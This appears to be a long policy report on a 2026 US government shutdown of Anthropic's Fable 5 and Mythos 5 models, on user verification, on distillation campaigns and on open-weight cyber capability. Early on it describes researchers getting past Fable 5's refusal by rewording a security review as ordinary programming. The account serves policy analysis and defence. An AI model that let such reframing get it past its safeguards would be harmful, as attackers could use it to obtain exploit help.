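Amazon would not discuss its report publicly. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who once helped the United States renegotiate international export rules on hacking software, read a copy and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers reworded the task as ordinary programming. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested whether the flaws were gone. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

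Such a demonstration helps attackers, but defenders also use it to confirm that a flaw is real and that a repair works. It is also far from a finished attack. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks.

During the two-week shutdown, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of these models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration reproduced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Kimi K2.7 matters most for judging the order, because anyone can download it and Commerce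 cannot switch it off. For the abilities that Amazon demonstrated, there was almost no difference between the restricted model and the best substitute, so by the formula in the previous section, the ban could prevent almost no harm.

Anthropic had strong reasons to want this result, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and its newest product was off sale. It also chose the models for the comparison and gave no success rates, which matter because a model that produces a working demonstration once in fifty attempts is less useful to an attacker than one that does so every time. But Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have contradicted a false account of it.

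Moussouris provides the closest thing to an independent check. She wrote that every capable model, including foreign ones that anyone can download, can do what the report describes. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. She gave her expert judgment of the report and did not describe repeating the tests on other models. Her evidence makes Anthropic's account more credible, but it does not replace a test by someone neither side chose.

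Many other specialists took the same view in an open letter that Stamos organized, which asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. According to SC Media, they wrote that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do what had alarmed the government. More than 40 people had signed by June 14. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 had signed by June 16, including security chiefs at Zoom and Sophos.

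The number of signatures adds limited weight to the letter. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so they were judging from public descriptions and their own work with the models. That work is still relevant, because they use several models every day and would notice if one were far ahead. SC Media also quotes critics of the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security startup, found its statements contradictory and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier described as a threat.

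### The government's case

Anthropic compared the capabilities exposed by the gap in its safeguards with those of other models. Officials were also worried about the capabilities the safeguards still blocked. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached, and Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Amazon found a small bypass within two days of the release, so it was reasonable to ask what a foreign intelligence service might find in two months.

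Other models did not match Mythos at full strength, either. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary that is otherwise critical of the order, reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and that Mythos Preview succeeded more often. A jailbreak that gave strangers the full abilities of Mythos 5 would have added real risk. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5, and again on June 12, that someone would probably find such a universal jailbreak eventually.

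But nobody had found one by June 12. Anthropic said that testers from the American and British governments, private organizations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours looking. It also said Amazon's technique had not reached any ability unique to Mythos. Digital Today reported that the government had the National Security Agency review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. When a congresswoman asked Kessler about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, he answered, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models.

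Anthropic's account of the government's testing casts doubt on this defense. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has described their view fairly, the government's own testers did not find the safeguards weak enough to explain the order. The government could settle the matter by publishing its evaluation, but it had given no official explanation by June 18, when a bipartisan group of House members demanded one (Duncan 2026).

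A separate worry was diversion, the export lawyers' term for an item reaching someone who should not have it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If they were right, this is the strongest argument for the order, because Mythos had abilities that other models lacked and a full shutdown would have cut the group off. But Albergotti could not identify the group or explain how it got in, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject during their talks about the order. The suspicion also does little to explain why Anthropic had to stop serving the public. If an intruder had got into the small Mythos program, the obvious remedy was to close that program until Anthropic found the account.

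Officials also say Anthropic left them no choice. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic's confidence had some basis in the technical evidence, but the company was asking officials to accept its own reading of a report about its own product.

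Anthropic was already in a dispute with the same administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, asked whether security concerns were really driving the order. The motive matters less here than the effect, since the reason for the order doesn't determine whether it reduced exposure.

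### What the ban achieved

Nobody got past the shutdown, so unlike most access controls it had no leakage. Even so, it could not have prevented much in nineteen days. In the previous section's invented example, criminals would cause 10 incidents a year with the new model and 4 with the best alternative, so a perfect ban lasting nineteen days, or about 0.05 years, would prevent roughly 0.3 incidents. That assumes the new model gives attackers something extra. For the abilities in Amazon's report, it gave them almost nothing extra, and they could use another model instead. Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers did this and "kept right at it" with GPT-5.5 and others. She gave no figures, but one would expect attackers to switch.

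The order may have prevented something that nobody has described publicly, such as continued use of Mythos by the suspected Chinese group. It may also have given Anthropic time to repair its safeguards before anyone found a worse bypass. If so, it worked like a product recall, which is a sensible response to a dangerous defect. But a recall has no reason to distinguish Americans from foreigners, and there is little evidence that the defect was dangerous.

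Defenders also lost access to the models. The vetted organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws went without it for at least two weeks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs the shutdown delayed. The loss to Fable 5's users was probably modest, since the model had been on sale for only three days and its safeguards blocked much security work. The loss of Mythos 5 probably mattered more.

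### What the bargaining achieved

During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company might not have done this without pressure, because it considered the behavior harmless and, by Sacks's account, had refused to change anything. However, the classifier is a safeguard rather than an access control. It applies to Americans and foreigners alike, and it stayed in place after the ban ended.

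The 99% figure also covers only one technique for obtaining one kind of help. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests, so someone who triggers the classifier can still get what Amazon's researchers got unless Opus refuses. The classifier is useful mainly if it also catches more dangerous requests that resemble the one in the report.

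Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris raised an objection about users the order was supposed to protect. She said that coding and debugging are the daily work of defense, and that the organizations most in need of help would get a weaker model and never qualify for Mythos.

Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, to share its misuse reports with the government before publishing them, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so only part of it resulted from the order. The Atlantic Council reports that, under Lutnick's letter of June 30, Mythos 5 would go only to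 approved US organizations. Foreign partners in Anthropic's program for defenders therefore had to wait longer than American ones, even though Anthropic no longer needed an export license to serve them.

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which change or assurance had satisfied the government. Lutnick referred only to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Without knowing what he weighed, one cannot say whether the classifier, the promises or the political damage from the ban led the government to lift the restrictions.

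The government had no legal power to order a repair, so it used an export rule as a threat. With that power, it could have sought the same classifier and the same promises without cutting anyone off. Since then the threat has applied to every American developer. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary review set out in President Trump's June 2 executive order. When OpenAI previewed its next models for the government in late June, it limited their first release at the government's request. Abroad, the shutdown renewed efforts to rely less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). If these efforts lead foreign companies to downloadable models, American developers will have fewer chances to notice misuse.

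The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after thirty days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The June order ended within thirty days, but Amazon's report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, would not have supported such a finding.

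## Can a provider tell who is using its model?

A provider can check fairly reliably that a real person with a genuine identity document opened an account. It has much more trouble finding out who else uses the account, who ultimately owns a customer's company, and what a customer intends to do with the answers. Many restrictions depend on facts that are harder to check, such as nationality in the June order.

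### What each check proves

A successful payment shows that somebody controls a working card or bank account, but that person may not be the one using the model. Payments are more useful for linking accounts to one another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that accounts the company traced to the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek shared payment methods and synchronized their requests.

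The provider also sees the internet address a request comes from, which gives the connection's rough location. Users can disguise this with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays traffic through another country. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that used VPNs while producing comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy. OpenAI judged that the accounts probably came from China and banned them. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese, but this is only a weak clue, since people in Singapore write it too.

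An identity document is better evidence of who a user is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that customers seeking certain abilities may have to show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card and take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans or digital IDs. A successful check shows that the person holding the phone looks like the photo on a document that seems genuine. Both companies use the contractor Persona, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

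The person who passed the check may not be the one who logs in a month later. OpenAI, which now calls its trusted access program Daybreak, therefore gave individual members until October 1, 2026 to register a physical security key. The key holds a secret code that is very hard to copy, so a thief who has only a stolen password can't log in. The key doesn't stop a member from passing the answers to someone else.

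For an organization, Anthropic asks for the legal name, address and business registration number, plus the identity document of the person applying. These show that the company exists, but Anthropic's published list does not include proof that the applicant works there. OpenAI reviews companies through a separate application, and the company's administrators then choose which employees get access. For one of its strongest cyber models, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from internet addresses approved in advance. Beyond that, it depends on its customers to know their own staff. That is reasonable for a bank that already vets its employees, but the check is weak if the customer vets its staff carelessly.

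### Nationality, ownership and intent

A driver's license usually doesn't show citizenship, so a person can pass Anthropic's identity check without revealing it. A passport shows one nationality, but some people have two. Even if it knew every user's nationality, Anthropic would have needed immigration papers to tell who fell under the June order, because green card holders were exempt.

Ownership is harder still to verify, because a company's registered owner may be another company in another country, with owners of its own. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the firm is only 36%, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. The majority-ownership rule Anthropic announced in September 2025 also covers other ownership structures that give control to companies from excluded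 regions, so it ought to cover the Singapore firm. But someone has to discover the structure first, and the documents Anthropic lists for business verification include nothing about shareholders. The owners can also change after the check.

The rule probably removed subsidiaries that were open about their owners, and it gave Anthropic clear grounds for closing others' accounts. It can't have had much effect on companies willing to lie. The largest campaign of fraudulent accounts that Anthropic has described began more than seven months later.

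Customers can't prove their intent with a document. OpenAI requires members of its program to request help only with systems that they own, operate or have permission to test, but it usually can't see who owns the code in a request. A known employer makes an honest purpose more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and people's purposes can change after a provider admits them. So the best evidence of intent is how a customer uses the model, which a provider can see only after granting access.

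User behavior reveals the most when misuse requires many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is ordinary, but if tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, someone is probably collecting training data for another model. An attacker who needs only one working piece of code leaves no such pattern, so the provider has to judge the attacker's request almost entirely in isolation.

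### When somebody else holds the account

All of these checks apply to whoever signs up. Many people reach a model through another company, and the provider may never learn that they exist.

Legitimate cloud platforms can also limit what a provider knows about its users. An organization in OpenAI's cyber program can use the models through Amazon's cloud service, under separate terms from OpenAI. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports OpenAI's warning that it sees less of the user and the purpose of a request on other companies' platforms. OpenAI may therefore limit its more permissive models there, and also for customers whose contracts stop it from keeping their data. Customers often have good reasons to ask for that privacy, but it removes the records that behavior checks depend on.

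Users are harder to identify when they buy access through resellers. Anthropic does not serve China, but companies there buy access from commercial services that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI laboratories with those of unrelated customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* cites a report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of passing on almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many office workers send.

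A user may not know which model is answering. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one inquiry, about analysing surveillance camera footage, was sent to a Kimi model and then routed to Claude. Anthropic linked the inquiry to the Chinese army.

Many people can also share an account without a reseller. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory, describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies advise providers to look for subscriptions with far more use than one person could generate, and for new accounts that use the maximum allowed from the start.

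### How many people a check gets wrong

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a trusted access program and 1,000 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the other 99,000. It admits 100 malicious users and turns away 1,980 legitimate ones. Leakage is 10%, and malicious users fall from 1% of applicants to about 0.1% of the people admitted. But more than two thirds of the people the provider rejects are legitimate.

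The table changes one thing about the example at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Malicious people with access | Legitimate people turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 1,980 |
| Only 100 of the 100,000 applicants are malicious | 10 | 1,998 |
| A stricter check stops 95% of malicious applicants and rejects 5% of the rest | 50 | 4,950 |
| Each malicious applicant tries up to five times | about 410 | 1,980 |
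| One malicious user who got in resells access to 300 who did not | 400 | 1,980 |

When malicious applicants are rare, the check turns away about 22 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops, compared with about two in the starting example. Whether the check is worthwhile can therefore depend on how many attackers the model attracts.

A good result on a single application is weak evidence about leakage, as the last two rows show. In the fourth row, every attempt has the same independent 10% chance of success. This is too simple, since some people would fail for the same reason each time and others would learn from their mistakes. In the fifth row, leakage rises to 40% even though the check works exactly as well as before.

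Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's public guidance on verification gives the rates needed to fill in such a table with real numbers. In its transparency data, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. That figure covers all kinds of violations, not just false identities, and leaves out the bad accounts Anthropic missed.

Wrongful rejections certainly happen, but they are just as hard to count. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologized and told people to apply again, without promising to readmit them. On the company's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says he lost access this way after more than a month as an approved member, then reapplied and was told he was ineligible. Support staff told him they could not change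 the result. This is one person's account, and the second decision may have been right. The user could not find out, because OpenAI doesn't explain the checks behind a refusal.

### The unauthorized users of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction on Claude Mythos Preview seems to have failed on April 7, 2026, the day the company announced the model, without anyone using a false identity. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access that day and had used the model regularly since. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that this person's access helped the group find the model.

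Bloomberg's report that unauthorized users accessed Anthropic's Mythos model rests on one unnamed source and documents that Bloomberg saw. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the company had found no sign that the incident affected its core systems.

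Bloomberg reported that the group did not use Mythos for hacking, so this leak probably caused little harm. It is more worrying as a sign of how long outsiders can keep using a model that a company has tried hard to restrict. Anthropic may have noticed the group before the story appeared, but nothing it said suggests so, and the group reportedly still had access when the story ran. People planning an attack would have had more reason to keep their access quiet than hobbyists in a chat group.

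David Lindner, a security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Even if each of 3,000 users had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that is a guess, because an incident at one contractor doesn't show who else got in.

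Anthropic could have reduced this risk by approving fewer people, since each added defender is another possible source of a leak, but the program was meant to let many organizations repair their software.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest leakage figures come from distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September, describes an attempt to extract its models' reasoning, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI linked the core of that campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

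| Accused | Period | Accounts | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | not given separately | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | before late February 2026 | hundreds | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | not given separately | over 13 million |
| Operators affiliated with Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million |
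| Group linked in part to Moonshot | peak on July 24 and 25, 2026 | over 4,000 | 16,000 |

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day over 45 days. An account used at that rate doesn't stand out, so a provider can find it only by noticing that thousands of others behave the same way. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

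Alibaba denied the accusation, according to Business Standard, and Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Anthropic says it matched technical traces of the requests to the companies' infrastructure and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies sometimes saw the same activity. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the underlying records. Both companies have commercial reasons to object to cheaper competitors.

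The American agencies largely endorsed the accusations in September and added two more companies, StepFun and Z.AI. But their advisory has at least one mistake. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until late September of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the error weakens the advisory because readers can't see the evidence and have to trust the agencies' account of it.

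Independent evidence suggests distillation is common, whoever ran each campaign. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese firms and universities use the output of American models to train their own. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal and is widespread elsewhere. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

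Other skeptics accept that the accounts existed but doubt that they mattered much. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert responded to Anthropic's February post in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. According to one Interconnects reader's summary, he argued that distillation has helped Chinese laboratories unevenly, that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible, and that limits on chips would matter more than policing answers. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so laboratories have less need of Claude or GPT. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set some laboratories back temporarily, mostly the independent ones. The research firm IDC objects to treating a good open model as evidence of copying, because that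 would let closed companies claim ownership of general technical progress.

These are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress, but they cast little doubt on the leakage. Anthropic's ban on customers in China failed to keep out some of the companies it most wanted to exclude, and several of them apparently had access for weeks at a time.

What a customer can get from a model also depends on its safeguards. When British and American government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, it was far behind the leading American models at building attacks on software, although it does well on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for attacks. This is a plausible guess,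 but nobody outside Moonshot knows what the model was trained on. If the guess is right, a customer with a false identity still could not easily get the most dangerous material.

### What a leaky check is still good for

Even when determined users get past them, checks like these can make misuse harder, leave records and let the provider close an account later. They can also inconvenience honest customers.

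Anthropic used its records to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, which it could not have done with people who downloaded an open-weight model. After finding that fraudulent accounts most often came through its offers for students, security researchers and startups, it tightened verification for those groups.

The best evidence on how much these measures hinder distillers comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The company estimated in October that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. It made Claude's reasoning harder to extract, limited persistent abusers' usage and began charging them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign's start, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra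 Capabilities*. At the pace of the Alibaba campaign, an account that lasted two hours would have sent about two requests. The operators could send requests faster, but that would make each account easier to spot.

Most of that improvement seems to have come from safeguards and monitoring behavior, and little from knowing who the customers were. The estimate also excludes any harvesting that Anthropic failed to detect. Success at one company may also move the harvesting to another. IBTimes UK, citing reporting by The Information based on unnamed sources, says Anthropic's tighter defenses pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If so, less leaked from Claude, but the Chinese laboratories kept learning from an equally strong American model.

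Monitoring can also wrongly flag legitimate users. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its new classifier below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If the provider in the invented example wrongly closed the accounts of 0.1% of its 97,020 legitimate users, it would lock out 97 people, almost as many as the 100 malicious users it was looking for. That is still far fewer than the 1,980 people it turned away at the start, which is an argument for checking applicants a little less strictly and monitoring them more closely afterwards.

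How much a ban achieves depends on how quickly the harm happens. A laboratory that wants to copy a model needs many answers, so closing its accounts after two hours prevents most of the loss, although the laboratory can keep the answers it has already collected. A criminal may need only one good answer, and would probably have it before anyone looked at the account.

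## Can excluded users get the same cyber capability elsewhere?

People a provider turns away can use another company's model or download one. For the abilities covered in Amazon's June 2026 report, they lost almost nothing by switching, but those abilities make up only a small part of an attack.

An attack that relies on a new software flaw has roughly four stages. The attacker finds a flaw, confirms that it is real and useful, builds an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw), and runs the operation, which may mean working through a company's network one machine at a time. Downloadable models can do much of the finding if someone has already narrowed down where to look, but they raise many false alarms. Until August 2026, the downloadable models that outsiders had tested could not build complete exploits for the hardest targets and rarely finished a long operation.

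An attacker has to get through all four stages, so a weakness at any one limits the whole attack. In an invented example, a restricted model succeeds at the four stages 90%, 90%, 50% and 80% of the time, and the best downloadable model succeeds 80%, 50%, 10% and 50% of the time. Multiplying the figures gives a 32% chance of a complete attack with the restricted model and 2% with the downloadable one. A criminal who can build exploits by hand half the time would raise the chance with the downloadable model to 10%. Losing the restricted model therefore reduces an expert's chance of success less than an amateur's.

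### Finding flaws and confirming them

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the flaws it showcased included a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in a related system, OpenBSD. Within two days, the security company AISLE had tried much smaller models on both. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort explains that he isolated the function (a short block of code) containing each flaw, added some notes on how the surrounding program worked, and asked eight small or cheap models whether the code had security problems. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw in a single reply, without any tools. The smallest used only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes.

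The models' results differed much more on the OpenBSD flaw. One of the eight reconstructed the whole problem and another reconstructed most of it. A third, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort had already done the hardest part of the search by choosing the function. Some of his prompts hinted at the kind of flaw to look for, and he accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models could find on their own in a large program. AISLE sells a system that finds and repairs flaws using whichever models work best, so the company benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

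After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the repair. Fort then gave six models the repaired code three times each. Only one correctly judged the code safe every time, and three raised a false alarm every time. False alarms matter a lot in a real search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always flags the flawed function but also flags 30% of the sound ones produces about 3,000 reports, and someone has to work out which one is real.

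Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a stricter test. Semgrep gave five models the entire file containing each flaw and eight attempts to find it. None of the five, which included the flagship models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then sold to the public, identified either flaw correctly. When Semgrep narrowed the task to the right function, all three flagship models recognized the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt, and the open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus did so in most. This suggests that in April people without Mythos Preview lacked a good way to search for flaws from scratch. However, a serious attacker would put in far more effort than eight attempts with a simple prompt. Semgrep also sells code-scanning software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models work best after conventional software has picked out suspicious code.

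In response to the objection about hand-picked code, AISLE used a program that feeds a whole codebase to small models piece by piece. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the smallest model, and also found new FreeBSD flaws that the maintainers confirmed. For OpenBSD, AISLE reports only candidate flaws. AISLE has published the program, so attackers can use it too. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* concludes that public models already have the abilities Anthropic wants to restrict, but Vidoc's summary also counts cases where a model only gets "meaningful traction" on a flaw.

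*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that after the release of Mythos Preview, 21 notable organizations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a file-transfer program that several AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

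Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in this part of the work lies mostly in confirming flaws. It raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by building an exploit for it. An excluded attacker can therefore still find flaws, but needs more time or expertise to tell which ones are real.

### Building exploits and running long operations

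The restricted model had a much clearer lead in building exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index and plotted models by date. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some early comparisons found the two about equal, but they used either a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

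If the trend had continued, ordinary leading models would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November 2026. Open-weight models would have taken longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July, put them four to seven months behind the best closed models.

The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest suited to a data analyst with no security background and the hardest needing ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second was a set of simulated company networks. AISI published results for only one of these, on which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the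 first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A larger limitation is that GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat April's jumps. Taken at face value, the estimate implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, four to seven months after ordinary closed models caught up.

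Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code and gives partial credit for progress. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, The Decoder reported. All of Kimi K3's credit was for partial progress. It did not gain full control with any of the flaws, while the American models gained it with 20 on average.

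The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that AISI had earlier used to test GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. The attack targets a network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models completed it six or seven times in ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April.

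The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also has no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attack attempts. Someone excluded from the restricted models could therefore choose between a strong public model that might refuse and a weaker downloadable one that would not. The 44-point difference in scores measures a vetted user's advantage over an excluded one, but it overstates the advantage of an ordinary public account over the downloadable model.

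A low success rate is less of an obstacle at stages of an attack where the attacker can retry unseen. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. An attacker can search code or build an exploit on their own computer, where nobody sees the failures, but each failed attempt on a company's network might alert someone.

Attempts with open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved, it cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus.

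*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate test that the security firm Irregular ran on its own machines. Irregular found the model strong on short, well-defined tasks and particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. So the July results do not mean that Kimi K3 was harmless when used by someone who could do the remaining steps.

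### Newer models on both sides

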